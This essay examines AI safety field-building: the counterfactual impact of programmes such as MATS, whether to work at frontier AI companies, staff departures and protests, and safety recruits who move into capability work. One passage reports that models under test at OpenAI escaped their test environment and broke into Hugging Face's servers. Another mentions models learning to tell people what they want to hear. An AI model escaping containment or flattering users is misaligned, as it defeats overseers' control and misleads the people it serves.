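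This second condition makes seniority important. Hundreds of people apply for some junior safety jobs, so a new graduate who gets one may take the place of another. A review that Thomas-Walters cites found the field short of senior mentors, experienced managers and grantmakers. An established researcher who can supervise others is more likely to fill a job that would have stayed empty, and may also make it possible to hire several junior people. None of the alumni figures gives extra weight to such a person.

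Moving someone into safety work sooner also has value. Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, replied to Thomas-Walters that the program's main goal is to get talented people into the field as fast as possible, including people who might have entered it anyway. If MATS saves someone a year, it has added one year of safety work rather than a whole career. But if AI systems will do most safety research in three years, that year is a third of the work the person could have contributed.

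### Comparing fellows with people who just missed out

Thomas-Walters examined 17 AI safety training programmes and found that none had published a comparison with people who did not take part. Only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their results. Those that discussed their counterfactual effect relied on participants' own opinions. In MATS's 2024 survey, for example, 78% of respondents said their publications would "possibly" or "probably" not have happened without the programme. The combined figure doesn't show how many chose only "possibly".

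Thirty percent of alumni in that survey would have attended MATS without any stipend, which Thomas-Walters thought might be the survey's most important result. People with that much motivation may well have entered the field regardless. If so, the survey mainly shows that MATS is good at choosing people. The inference is reasonable but not certain, since a student might offer to attend for free because they know of no other way to find a mentor.

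Comparing accepted applicants with rejected ones is a simple way to separate a programme's effect on people from its skill in choosing them. Programmes usually score applicants, accept those above a cutoff and keep everyone's contact details. Applicants just above the cutoff should differ little from those just below it, except that they took part. If many more of those just above it work in safety 18 months later, the programme probably made the difference. Researchers call this a regression discontinuity design and have used it to study early-career grants and a programme for start-ups.

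The method works best when scores near the cutoff depend a lot on chance, and *MATS fellow selection* suggests that they do. The information in applications explained only about a quarter of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows. A coding test predicted who got in but not how well fellows performed.

MATS also has enough applicants to attempt such a study. About 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 programme. It made around 120 offers and put another 63 applicants on a waiting list. If 80% of the fellows and 60% of the people on the waiting list were working full time in AI safety 18 months later, the difference would be 20 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6 to 34. MATS would probably have had an effect, but its size would be very uncertain. The comparison would also overstate the effect, because the average fellow was a stronger applicant than the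 average person on the waiting list. Comparing only people near the cutoff would be fairer but would leave too few people, so Thomas-Walters proposes combining data from several programmes.

Kidd had several objections to experiments on MATS's admissions. Mentors volunteer their time and choose their own fellows, and many would refuse to work with someone picked by lottery. The most valuable results, such as new organisations, can take 6 to 18 months to appear, which is a long time if AGI is only a few years away. These are good reasons not to assign places at random, but as Thomas-Walters pointed out, they do not count against looking up what happened to people MATS has already rejected.

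Another organiser objected that the best three participants in a group of 15 may achieve more than the other 12 combined, and that a comparison of people near the cutoff would miss them. Thomas-Walters replied that outstanding applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. Both points apply to established capability researchers. A single researcher could contribute more than a whole class of students, but could also move into safety without any programme, as Bengio did.

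Some better evidence may exist in private. Kidd said that Coefficient had investigated MATS's impact in detail several times but never published the results. ML4Good, which runs short training camps, released its own assessment after Thomas-Walters's article and said it would try to include a comparison group for its next cohort.

### How many had been capability researchers

None of these sources reports how many people did capability research before they joined the safety field. MATS's 2024 report gives only respondents' highest degrees, which were a bachelor's for 40%, a master's for 40% and a doctorate for 20%. This suggests a young group, but degrees are a poor guide to experience in capability research, because many engineers who train large models have no doctorate. One respondent had worked as a machine-learning engineer before MATS and thought they might have become a better engineer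 by staying in that job, but the report does not describe what they had been building.

Clay's dataset might contain the answer, since LinkedIn profiles list earlier jobs, but Clay analysed only the fellowships. In the study of AI Safety Camp, the assessors counted only people who had published nothing on AI before the camp, then excluded those with other AI research experience. This was sensible for a programme aimed at newcomers, but it would have left out almost any capability researcher who had changed direction. Arkose tried hardest to reach such researchers but never published a count of transitions.

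Bergal asked nine people whose work in the field seemed especially valuable, including one at Google DeepMind and one at OpenAI, how they had come to do it. Most had become interested at school or university, and none described an earlier career in capability research. One of the nine, Neel Nanda, now a senior research scientist at DeepMind, had nearly accepted a job at a trading firm. Bergal chose the nine to illustrate the value of field-building, so they are not a representative sample.

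A study that could settle the matter would start with capability researchers, before anyone knew which of them would move. It could follow 2,000 people who were doing capability research in January 2023, some drawn from conference papers and others from the contributor lists that companies have published with their models. Two readers would classify each person's main work for each following year, using the same definitions throughout and not knowing whether a recruiter had contacted that person. A move would count only if it lasted at least two years, which would exclude Schulman's five months at Anthropic.

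The sample has to be large because transitions are probably rare. If 0.5% of capability researchers moved into safety each year, 2,000 people would produce about 30 transitions in three years, enough to estimate the rate to within roughly a third to a half. A sample of 200 would produce about three. Classifying people at frontier AI companies would be difficult because many publish little and have job titles such as "member of technical staff". The investigators would have to ask them, or their former colleagues, what work they did.

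Kidd has suggested a related project, a database of how each person working in AI safety got there. It would show what share of the field had once done capability research, but not what share of capability researchers ever move into safety, because it would leave out everyone who considered safety work and stayed where they were.

Neither project could prove that recruiters caused a move. The effect would be too small to detect by emailing a random half of a list of capability researchers and later comparing how many in each half had moved. Suppose 1% of researchers would move within three years without any contact. At the 2.3% response rate of Arkose's emails, the share would rise only to 1.23% even if a tenth of those who responded moved because of the email. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 33,000 researchers in each half, and AI Impacts could find contact details for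 only around 20,000.

A waiting-list trial among people who ask for a call is much more practical. If 5% of them would move anyway, and a prompt call raised this to 15%, the trial would need about 140 people in each group, or 280 in total, which is fewer than the 311 people Arkose spoke to.

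## Joining, staying in or leaving a frontier AI company

Someone who already builds AI at a frontier company can act on their worries without a fellowship or an introductory call. They can move to the company's safety team, stay in capability work and press for caution, or leave. People in the safety field disagree about which is best, and some think nobody who takes the danger seriously should work at such a company in any role.

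### Advice that depends on the job

*Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a review by the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, gives its recommendation as "it's complicated". 80,000 Hours drew on three surveys of people it regarded as experts. It revised the review substantially in August 2024 and has since added some events from 2025.

The advice depends mostly on the job. 80,000 Hours recommends jobs in technical safety research, some governance work, writing the company's rules for releasing new systems, and protecting its models from theft. Safety researchers inside a company can use stronger models and more computing power than outsiders, and they know the people who would have to adopt their methods. 80,000 Hours thinks such a job can reduce risk even if the company as a whole increases it.

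It advises against most other jobs at these companies, including capability research, sales, fundraising and marketing, because they mainly bring dangerous systems closer. It makes an exception for people who fully trust the company's leaders. Among engineering jobs, it ranks building larger models as the most harmful and adapting finished models as the least. That ranking is now a poor guide to choosing a team, because companies have since found large gains from training models further after the initial stage.

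80,000 Hours also discloses that Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of its largest funder, Coefficient Giving, is married to Anthropic's president, who owns equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI. The review cites an outside rating from around 2024 that placed Anthropic first among frontier companies for avoiding extreme risks.

### Eleven anonymous answers

80,000 Hours asked 22 well-informed people whether someone who wants to reduce AI risk should take a job that advances capabilities. It received 11 answers, which it published in *Anonymous advice*.

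Four of the 11 would refuse such work by default. One thought capability work hastens disaster, and that this far outweighs any good influence on colleagues. Another advised finding a company that neither advances the state of the art nor publishes its methods. A third thought it especially important for very talented people to choose safety, because they account for much of the progress.

Most of the others would accept some of these jobs. One objected to work on the main obstacles to AGI, such as making large models cheaper to train, but told students not to worry about their projects. Another thought the outcome would depend on whether the leading companies could deal with one another in good faith, so an employee who built trust between them could do more good than harm.

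Even experts who were open to capability jobs worried about how the jobs would change people. One expert could easily imagine a recruit who joins to learn skills, befriends AI researchers, and ends up thinking the risk is overblown without ever hearing a good argument for that. This expert favoured such jobs only for people who keep friends who worry about AI. Another had noticed that employees of frontier AI companies tend to believe alignment will be fairly easy.

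One expert estimated the harm from adding one capability researcher. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS in 2021, so one more researcher increases capability work by only 1/6,000, which seemed small compared with what that person could learn and later do for safety. But a small share of a large effect can still matter. If progress depends only on those 6,000 people, each year that one of them works brings AGI about 88 minutes closer. In a safety field of 1,000 people, each person then loses 88 minutes, which in total is about two months of one person's time.

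On these assumptions, a year in capability research is worthwhile if it adds more than two months of safety work later. If only 1,000 people drive progress, that year has to add a year of safety work. A junior engineer who learns quickly and then moves to safety work might manage that, but someone who keeps getting promoted and never leaves capability research would not.

### How each choice could reduce risk

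A safety team helps if it finds problems that other staff have missed and the company acts on them. Its members depend on the company for computing power, information and permission. They can also gradually lose their purpose. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies encouraging applicants for safety jobs to try other roles.

Safety researchers have debated how much a small team could do at a careless company. One imagined a company with about 1,000 researchers, ten of them worried about safety. Those ten could install safeguards that needed few resources, as long as the company found it easier to let them than to fire them. Optimists thought the ten might get 3% of the company's computing power. A sceptic guessed 0.3%, because the ten were only 1% of the researchers and a company would give less than an average share to work it did not value. The sceptic also thought that nearly every useful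 safeguard makes somebody else's job harder. If so, the team would soon need the support of managers who did not share its worries.

A capability researcher who stays and argues for caution needs to be good at the job, because colleagues take criticism more seriously from a high performer. One of the anonymous experts recommended spending at least 95% of working time on doing the job well. In a 2,000-hour year, that means at least 1,900 hours making the company's models more capable and at most 100 questioning its decisions. The researcher would have to achieve a great deal in those 100 hours. 80,000 Hours thinks the hope of influencing a company should not be a main reason to work there, and the expert who worried about recruits' changing views would take a job to influence a company only if the job were very senior.

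Staying can also make leaving harder. Pay packages often reward people for each additional year they stay, and an employee who owns shares loses money if the company slows down. 80,000 Hours therefore advises people to keep savings and friends outside the company, and to ask themselves regularly whether they could still resign.

Leaving can slow the company down, free a skilled person for safety work and give outsiders a credible warning. A company that loses good staff over safety also has a commercial reason to take it more seriously. After Jan Leike moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in May 2024, Fortune (2024) suggested that engineers might avoid companies they thought reckless, and that Anthropic had gained most from this so far. But an engineer who does capability work at the more careful company is still speeding up AI, and may make the race closer.

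### The case for always refusing

One AI safety advocate's standard answer to software engineers who ask whether to join a frontier AI company is no. Capability research is these companies' main product, and the advocate thinks none of them is on course to control what it is building. The answer is the same for people who would only do safety research, because the companies can use much of that research to improve their products, and its existence makes continued development look more responsible than it is.

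The advocate also rejected the usual reasons for making an exception. A newcomer cannot steer a company against its financial interests, and many of the safety-minded people who tried at OpenAI have left. Anyone good enough to be hired could already do useful research elsewhere. Would-be whistleblowers may be too junior to see the important evidence. They can also usually blow the whistle only once, so they may wait too long for proof that would convince the public.

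In November 2025, when the philosopher Joe Carlsmith took a job helping to design the character of Anthropic's Claude models, he answered several of these objections in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. He agreed with much of the case against the companies. He put the chance that their technology destroys humanity's future in double digits and thought no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence. He wrote that in a wiser world, nobody would allow Anthropic or its rivals to try to build it.

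Carlsmith still expected Anthropic to do more good than harm, because a leading company can study the most advanced models, show the public evidence of danger and support regulation. He also thought his decision did not depend on this, because an employee normally strengthens whatever the company is doing, but some jobs push in a better direction than the company does. To keep his independence, he agreed with Anthropic that he needed its approval only for writing about his work there. He planned to leave if he could no longer speak freely enough, or if he concluded that joining had been a mistake.

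One reader thought the essay made a better case for refusing the job than for taking it, and that Carlsmith should have worked for an international treaty instead. Another replied that Carlsmith had weighed the same considerations differently. His reasoning is easier to accept for his own job than for capability research, because an engineer who makes training more efficient cannot claim that the work itself has a better effect than the company as a whole.

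The strictest view therefore depends on the claim that companies either ignore safety staff's work or use it mainly to move faster. If a company sometimes delays a release or changes a model because of what its safety staff find, refusing every job gives up some protection. The advocate's doubts about whistleblowing also look weaker since Jacob Coxon's resignation, because he drew wide attention without any secret document to show.

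### Who remains when the worried leave

A common argument for staying is that the most concerned people will be the first to leave, so the least concerned will build AGI. When an advocate proposed in 2022 to talk AGI researchers out of their work, one reader asked whether DeepMind's researchers, who took alignment at least a little seriously, would lose the race to people at Meta who did not. The advocate replied that a researcher's sympathy for alignment matters little if their work mainly speeds up AGI.

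If 100 of a company's 1,000 researchers are seriously worried and 50 of them resign, the worried share falls from 10% to about 5%. This makes the company more dangerous only if those 50 people influenced its decisions. Someone who reviews models before release may have had a large influence. A worried engineer who never raises the subject and has no say over releases only speeds up the company's work, so their leaving doesn't make the company more reckless.

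The case for staying also depends on how many safety staff a company has. One safety researcher usually advises people against leaving a company with very few, though this depends on their skills. The researcher thinks one more person makes much less difference to safeguards at Anthropic, where many others would install them anyway. Carlsmith accepted that he was adding to a worrying concentration of safety talent in one company.

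Employees can change a company's course when enough of them act together. OpenAI's staff helped bring Sam Altman back in November 2023 by threatening to leave, although the board had accused him of dishonesty. A worried minority could not have made the same threat as effectively, and would become weaker still if its members resigned one at a time.

The argument also applies to whole companies. An Anthropic employee has argued that if Anthropic dropped out of the race, competitors who did not believe in the risks would be delighted and find it easier to recruit people who wanted to win. This is plausible if rivals are close behind and can hire the staff and buy the chips that Anthropic gives up, but less so if a company is far ahead or its withdrawal persuades governments to restrain the others.

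People with safety concerns who leave a frontier AI company sometimes stay in the industry. Seven people left OpenAI in 2021 to found Anthropic, partly because of disagreements about safety. In 2023, Anthropic published a policy that tied its development of more capable models to safety measures. 80,000 Hours thinks this influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar policies within about a year. The founders might never have got such a policy adopted if they had stayed at OpenAI, but they also created one of OpenAI's strongest competitors.

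### Whether someone else would do the same work

80,000 Hours thinks it is a weak argument for a worried engineer to say that staying does no harm because the company would otherwise hire someone else. Companies try to hire the best candidate, so the next choice would probably do the job less well, and high salaries and fast hiring suggest that good people are scarce. High pay is stronger evidence of scarcity among star researchers than among ordinary engineers, since companies may compete for a few people and still have plenty of good applicants for other jobs.

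The effect of leaving also depends on where the replacement comes from. Suppose a researcher at company A produces 100 units of capability progress a year and then leaves. Company A hires someone from company B who produces 90, and company B hires a newcomer to frontier research who produces 70. Company A loses only 10 units a year, but the two companies' combined output falls from 190 to 160, so the field loses 30.

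| Who replaces the researcher | Yearly loss to company A | Yearly loss to both companies together |
|---|---|---|
| An equally good newcomer (100 units) | 0 | 0 |
| A slightly weaker newcomer (90 units) | 10 | 10 |
| A researcher from company B (90), whose place goes to a newcomer (70) | 10 | 30 |
| A researcher from company B (90), whose place stays empty | 10 | 100 |

A departing researcher is therefore fully replaceable only if equally good people are available outside frontier research. The loss is also smaller if colleagues can use the researcher's share of chips for their own experiments, or if AI systems can take over much of the work.

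People who excuse their capability work by saying they are replaceable should not count the full value of their safety work, because the same reasoning applies to safety jobs.

Some engineers combine the two arguments for staying by saying that a replacement would write the same code but care less about the danger. This is true only if the company could easily replace their engineering but not their cautious influence. That could be the case for a manager of average technical ability who often persuades the company to run another test, but it is unlikely for a brilliant engineer who has never done so and whose departure would slow the company down. 80,000 Hours also objects on moral grounds that people have a strong reason not to do harmful work themselves, even if someone else would do it.

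### What safety teams and protests changed

OpenAI provides the best-documented evidence on whether insiders can change a company. In 2023 it publicly promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to its Superalignment team, over four years. The team also had a clear purpose and a famous co-leader, Ilya Sutskever, but it reportedly did not receive the promised computing power. In spring 2024, several senior members left, citing a lack of support, and OpenAI then dissolved the team.

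Protest worked better on another issue that spring. OpenAI had threatened departing employees with financial loss unless they signed agreements never to criticise it, and it stopped after a public outcry. The demand was narrow and easy to meet, and refusing it would have embarrassed the company.

In June 2024, 11 current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter saying that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained that the signatories gave few details of the recklessness they alleged. Two months later, Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left OpenAI, told Fortune (2024) that publishing research on the risks of AGI had become harder at the company and that its communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what it published. He suspected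 that others had left for similar reasons, though he could not speak for all of them.

People have disagreed about how many of these departures were protests. One safety researcher who had talked with many former employees thought most had left because they found the work unpleasant and expected to do better research elsewhere. Another counted about six who had criticised OpenAI's attitude to risk as they left. Both accounts may be right, since people can leave for a better job and still criticise the company when they go.

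OpenAI had also created a Preparedness team to assess catastrophic risks from its models. Obsolete reported that the team's head, who took over in July 2024, gave up the role within a year and became an intern at the company to do technical work again. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left in July 2026 as OpenAI merged safety and research under a new vice-president. A merger like this can give safety staff more say in how the company trains its models, or leave them reporting to someone whose main job is to make the models better.

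The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of that month. OpenAI denied this and said its experts on biological, cyber and other risks now reported to a new head of safety. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) says both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams had taken over these areas. The work may therefore have continued, but the timing attracted criticism. Only weeks earlier, models that OpenAI was testing had escaped from their test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

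Employees had meanwhile begun to organise across companies. Earlier in 2026, hundreds of people at Google and OpenAI signed a joint letter urging limits on military uses of AI. Anthropic had refused terms that the US government wanted, and the signatories feared that officials would play the companies off against one another. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* quotes their reasoning that this pressure works only "if none of us know where the others stand". A joint letter can show each company's staff that staff at rival companies agree with them.

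The July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier", on slowing frontier development, drew much wider support. The software developer Simon Willison noted that its signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the blogger Zvi stressed that the signatories were asking the US government to help prepare for a possible slowdown and did not call for an immediate one.

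ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the idea. Because so many executives signed, the letter is better evidence of agreement within the companies than of employees overruling their managers. It also didn't commit anyone to stop anything. The signatories' explanation was that every company is under pressure not to slow down alone, which is a reason to doubt that employees of one company could persuade it to do so. John Schulman, who signed, wanted the companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government became involved.

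Safety staff who work with outsiders may also put their jobs at risk. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident, although talking to METR was part of his job. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. OpenAI said they had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026)).

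Outsiders cannot tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared. Either way, the dismissals could make colleagues more cautious about talking to outside evaluators. The three researchers feared that the dismissals had already made people less willing to disagree openly, and asked OpenAI to keep its promise to let independent monitors work inside the company.

Coxon's resignation had its clearest effects outside Anthropic. Within days, three senators with very different views on AI were backing the same bill, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). The Speaker of the New York City Council then asked him to testify as the council considered its own AI safeguards (The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026)).

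## When recruitment for safety feeds capability work

Jacob Coxon left capability research because he thought it dangerous, but some people who are recruited or trained for safety work later move into capability work, a problem called leakage. Recruits who stay in safety research can still speed up AI development if companies use their findings to build better products. Some researchers also continue doing capability work but describe it as safety.

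### Fellows who went into capability work

The broadest estimate of how many fellows go on to capability work comes from Clay's dataset of 647 fellowship alumni. Replying to a reader who called this the biggest unanswered question about these programmes, Clay said that about 4.5% of the alumni, or around 30 people, worked at frontier AI companies outside the safety teams.

This figure could be too high, because people outside a safety team may work on policy or security rather than capabilities. It could also be too low, because it leaves out anyone doing capability work at a university or a smaller company. Clay made the estimate quickly and did not give the breakdown by company or role that the reader had asked for. The dataset misses the half to two-thirds of alumni who do not list their fellowship on LinkedIn. If those people were twice as likely as the alumni in the dataset to hold such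 jobs, the share among all alumni would be about 7%.

MATS surveyed its early alumni and found only one person in 72 working on capabilities. Two more gave that answer too late to be included in the statistics, and MATS's correction describes the work of all three. One was on Anthropic's pretraining team, which does the large-scale initial training of the company's models. Another did both alignment and pretraining there. The third was at an incubator for start-ups meant to improve AI safety, which sounds more like safety work than capability work.

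Three people are too few to show a pattern, but it makes sense that fellows would move into capability work at Anthropic. Some have mentors there, and a person who worries about AI will find a capability job easier to accept at a company with a good reputation for safety, even though that reputation doesn't change the work.

In March 2026, a MATS organiser gave a less favourable figure in the discussion of *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, writing that alumni in safety jobs outnumbered those in capability jobs by eight to one. If about 80% of the 446 alumni work in safety or security, as MATS reports, then about 10%, or 45 people, work on capabilities. That is seven times the share in the earlier survey. People who had left safety may not have answered the survey, or companies may have hired more alumni since then.

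### How much leakage a programme can afford

Ryan Kidd has defended MATS against the charge that it feeds capability research. He argues that far fewer people work on safety than on capabilities, so one more person adds more to safety research than to capability research. A programme can therefore do good overall even if some of its alumni go on to do capability research.

A participant in the March discussion illustrated this with invented numbers. Suppose there are 10,000 capability researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, a ratio of 10 to 1. MATS then sends 500 people into each group, which the participant considered a very pessimistic assumption. The ratio falls to 7 to 1, with 10,500 capability researchers and 1,500 safety researchers.

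A better ratio is not enough to show that the programme helped, because the extra 500 capability researchers still do harm. Whether the gain outweighs the harm depends on how the value of research grows with the number of researchers. Under the logarithmic model, in which each doubling of a field matters equally, adding *s* people to *S* safety researchers and *c* people to *C* capability researchers changes the value of the situation by

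*a* ln(1 + *s*/*S*) − *b* ln(1 + *c*/*C*).

If *a* and *b* are equal, this is positive whenever *s*/*S* is greater than *c*/*C*. In other words, the programme helps if it enlarges the safety field by a greater percentage than it enlarges capability research. Rearranging gives the largest amount of leakage the programme can afford:

*c*/*s* < *C*/*S*.

With 10,000 capability researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, the programme does good as long as it sends fewer than ten people into capability work for each person it sends into safety. In the participant's example, 500 recruits enlarge the safety field by 50% but capability research by only 5%. The programme would have to send 5,000 people into capability work to cancel out the benefit of sending 500 into safety.

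MATS's reported ratio of eight safety recruits to one capability recruit works out to 0.125 capability recruits for each safety recruit, one-eightieth of the limit. The MATS organiser who gave that ratio thought the break-even point was probably closer to 100 capability researchers for each safety researcher, though he or she also considered ten reasonable. The formula gives 100 if 100 times as many people work on capabilities as on safety.

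But these figures count where alumni work, and the formula is based on how many people the programme put there. Many of the safety alumni would have entered the field anyway. If only a tenth of them work in safety because of MATS, while all of the capability alumni work in capabilities because of it, MATS would have added about 36 people to safety research and 45 to capability research, or 1.25 capability recruits for each safety recruit. Even on this harsh assumption, the ratio is well below the limit of ten.

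The ability of the leaked recruits makes more difference. If each achieves as much as *k* average capability researchers, and the safety recruits are only average for their field, the limit falls from *C*/*S* to *C*/(*kS*). In the harsh case, MATS would do harm overall if each of its leaked alumni achieved more than eight average capability researchers would. That is plausible for one or two people, but a lot to assume of all 45. Frontier AI companies can choose from many applicants, and they can pay far more than safety organisations for those they most want.

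The limit also falls if only 1,000 people drive general progress, or if a given percentage increase in capability research does more harm than the same increase in safety research does good. The table compares several limits with MATS's reported leakage and with the harsh case.

| Assumption | Most capability recruits per safety recruit | Does 0.125 pass? | Does 1.25 pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 capability and 1,000 safety researchers | 10 | Yes | Yes |
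| The same, but leaked recruits are five times as productive as average | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Only 1,000 people drive capability progress | 1 | Yes | No |
| Only 1,000 people drive progress, and *b* is ten times *a* | 0.1 | No | No |
| Only the speed of capability progress matters | 0 | No | No |

The last row describes someone who doubts that safety research will succeed and cares only about delaying AGI. If progress depends only on the number of researchers, 45 extra people among 10,000 bring AGI about 1.6 days closer for each year they work. This person would count only that lost time, while someone who expects safety research to succeed may accept it in return for the alumni who do safety work.

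Even then, a programme could help by keeping people out of capability research. Around 10% of MATS alumni appear to do capability work now. If more than 10% of them would have done it without MATS, the programme has reduced the number of capability researchers. This is plausible, because MATS selects people with the skills that AI companies want, and many of them might otherwise have gone straight to one. Nobody has measured this effect, but a follow-up of rejected applicants could record how many went into capability work as well as safety.

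Researchers recruited for safety who end up in capability work may still benefit safety. One participant in the March discussion thought that capability researchers who know about safety would be quicker to notice new evidence of danger and change direction. They could also use what they had learned to make AI systems more capable. The participant guessed that the benefit would outweigh this risk, but gave no evidence.

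### From Epoch AI to Google DeepMind

The best-known recent case of leakage involved a nonprofit, Epoch AI, rather than a fellowship. Epoch, co-founded in 2022 by Tamay Besiroglu, measures trends in AI and forecasts its effects. People worried about AI safety used its research, and the field's largest funder supported it. In April 2025, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), who had all worked at Epoch, announced Mechanize, a company that would build simulated workplaces, tests and training data to make possible "the full automation of the economy".

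The founders described the market as enormous because employers pay workers about $18 trillion a year in the United States and $60 trillion worldwide. They expected automation to bring abundance and higher living standards, and wanted this "as soon as possible". One of their investors was Daniel Gross, a co-founder of Safe Superintelligence. Fortune reported that Holly Elmore, who directs the campaign group PauseAI US, called Besiroglu a traitor.

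Measuring AI and improving it require similar skills. To test whether an AI agent can repair a program, a researcher builds a simulated computer, gives the agent a faulty program and writes a grader that checks the repair. If the researcher only records the score, the test is a benchmark. If a company lets the agent try thousands of times and uses the grader's scores as rewards, the same setup trains the agent to write better software. People who have learned to build good tests of AI therefore have many of the skills a company like Mechanize needs.

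People in the safety field disagreed about whether the founders had betrayed anyone. Critics pointed out that Epoch had appealed for donations and advertised jobs on a forum where many readers cared about AI risk. One asked whether an organisation whose views change should return money it raised under its old ones. Defenders replied that Epoch had set out to understand AI, not to take a position on safety, and that the three founders had been openly sceptical about the standard arguments that AI is dangerous. On this view, the founders were acting on their beliefs, which their critics had misjudged.

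Another of Epoch's founders, who stayed, said its staff held a variety of views. He had helped to start it partly to gather evidence about AI risk, and had become more sceptical of the risk as he learned more. He now supported faster AI development on balance, though he worried that AI would concentrate power in a few hands. People who study AI risk closely do not always become more concerned about it, so a funder cannot prevent this kind of leakage just by checking whether applicants are worried when they apply.

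One of Mechanize's investors defended it in the same discussion, saying they were much more afraid of AI systems that could do the work of brilliant scientists than of ones that automated ordinary jobs. But Mechanize concentrated on software engineering, which is also a large part of AI research. An AI agent that programs better can help a company build the next model, so the two kinds of automation are hard to separate.

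Mechanize raised $9.1 million in 2026 at a valuation of $500 million. That August, SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026) reported that Google was discussing a deal to license Mechanize's technology and hire some of its staff. Google's coding agents had a weaker reputation than those of Anthropic and OpenAI, and Dina (2026), in *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup*, described the deal as a possible shortcut for Google.

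By September, Google had completed a deal to acquire talent from Mechanize. IT之家's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), which relayed a Business Insider story in Chinese, reported that Besiroglu had joined Google DeepMind in August, as had more than ten Mechanize engineers. Most of them were working on mid-training, a stage between a model's initial training and its final adjustments. Besiroglu was helping a frontier AI company catch up with its rivals within a year and a half of leaving the nonprofit he had co-founded, which safety donors had supported.

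Google was reportedly considering paying $1.5 billion for Mechanize, a company of 35 people. That is about $43 million a person, though part of the money would have paid for technology. Nobody would pay that much for an average engineer, so the price gives a rough idea of how unusual recruits who leave safety for capability work can be. However, the three founders might have started a similar company without working at Epoch, so safety donors may be responsible for only a small part of what Mechanize achieved.

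### Whether to count the companies themselves

The founding of the frontier AI companies may be the largest case of leakage. A participant in the March discussion pointed out that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all grew, loosely speaking, out of efforts to get people to take the dangers of AI seriously. The participant thought that if those efforts count as field-building, field-building has probably done much more harm than good so far.

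In the harsh case, MATS adds 36 people to a safety field of 1,000, an increase of 3.6%. Under the break-even rule, one alumnus would cancel that gain by founding a company that increased the world's capability research by 3.6%. No MATS alumnus is known to have done so, but the founders of OpenAI and DeepMind surely increased capability research by more than that.

Defenders of field-building replied that anyone who blames it for these companies must also credit it with the whole movement to reduce AI risk. One defender doubted that slower AI progress would have given the world much more time, and thought that without the movement people would face the same dangers with less understanding of them and less time to prepare usefully. The same defender added that companies now invest so much in AI for ordinary commercial reasons that new recruits from the safety field can hardly speed up progress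 by a comparable amount.

The point about future recruits is convincing. A programme that sends 45 people into an industry with thousands of researchers changes that industry far less than three founders who start a company before most investors are interested. The argument about the past is much harder to settle because it depends on how soon someone else would have built large language models without OpenAI.

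The March essay concedes that field-building can empower people who go on to make things worse, and cites the collapse of Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX as an example of harm done by people connected with the movement. Its author still thinks the benefits have been much larger. Another participant expected some programmes to be extremely good and others extremely bad, depending on where they send people. This participant distrusted programmes that mostly place people where they have reasons to build more powerful AI or gain power for themselves, and preferred those whose alumni have reasons to help others understand what is happening.

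### Safety research that makes better products

Leakage can also happen without anyone changing jobs. One critic in the March discussion wanted to count alignment researchers as leakage if their methods work on today's systems but will fail on much more capable ones. The critic argued that such methods make AI reliable enough to sell without solving the problem that could make it catastrophic. The critic no longer believed the most extreme version of this argument, but knew people who did.

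Critics' most common example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Before companies adopted it, language models were awkward to use because they had only been trained to continue text. Someone who asked GPT-3 to explain the Moon landing to a child might get a list of similar requests, since such lists are common on the web. Training on people's preferences taught models to answer the request.

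In OpenAI's 2022 tests, people preferred answers from a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Training the largest InstructGPT model with human feedback took less than 2% of the computing power that OpenAI had used for GPT-3's initial training. The method was publicly available, and a company could use it to make a much more useful product at a small additional cost.

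Critics argue that research on human feedback sped up commercial AI in two ways. It made existing models more valuable, and it helped produce ChatGPT, whose success led investors and rival companies to spend far more on AI. The second effect was probably much larger. Even if human feedback added little to the underlying intelligence of language models, it may have helped start the spending race that funded later advances.

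Paul Christiano, the lead author of the 2017 paper on the method, defended this research in a 2023 essay. He argued that researchers could hardly make progress on harder alignment problems until they had tried the simplest solutions. If nobody knew how to train a model to follow an instruction that people can easily check, it would be difficult to study what happens when a model's work becomes too complicated for people to judge. Human feedback also let safety researchers see new failures in practice, such as models that learn to tell people what they want to hear.

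Christiano also thought companies would have done much the same thing without help from the safety field. They could already improve a model by training it to imitate good answers that people had written, which at the time worked nearly as well as human feedback. As models became more capable, companies would have had stronger commercial reasons to try human feedback. And if they had taken longer to make models useful, people might have underestimated AI for longer, and progress might then have been faster and more abrupt.

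This defence claims that the research was necessary for safety and that companies would have developed the method anyway, but these claims partly undermine each other. If companies would have developed the method six months later, safety researchers brought the commercial boom forward by at most six months, but they also gave the safety field only a six-month head start on studying the method. A defender who discounts the harm because the method was inevitable must also discount the research's value to safety.

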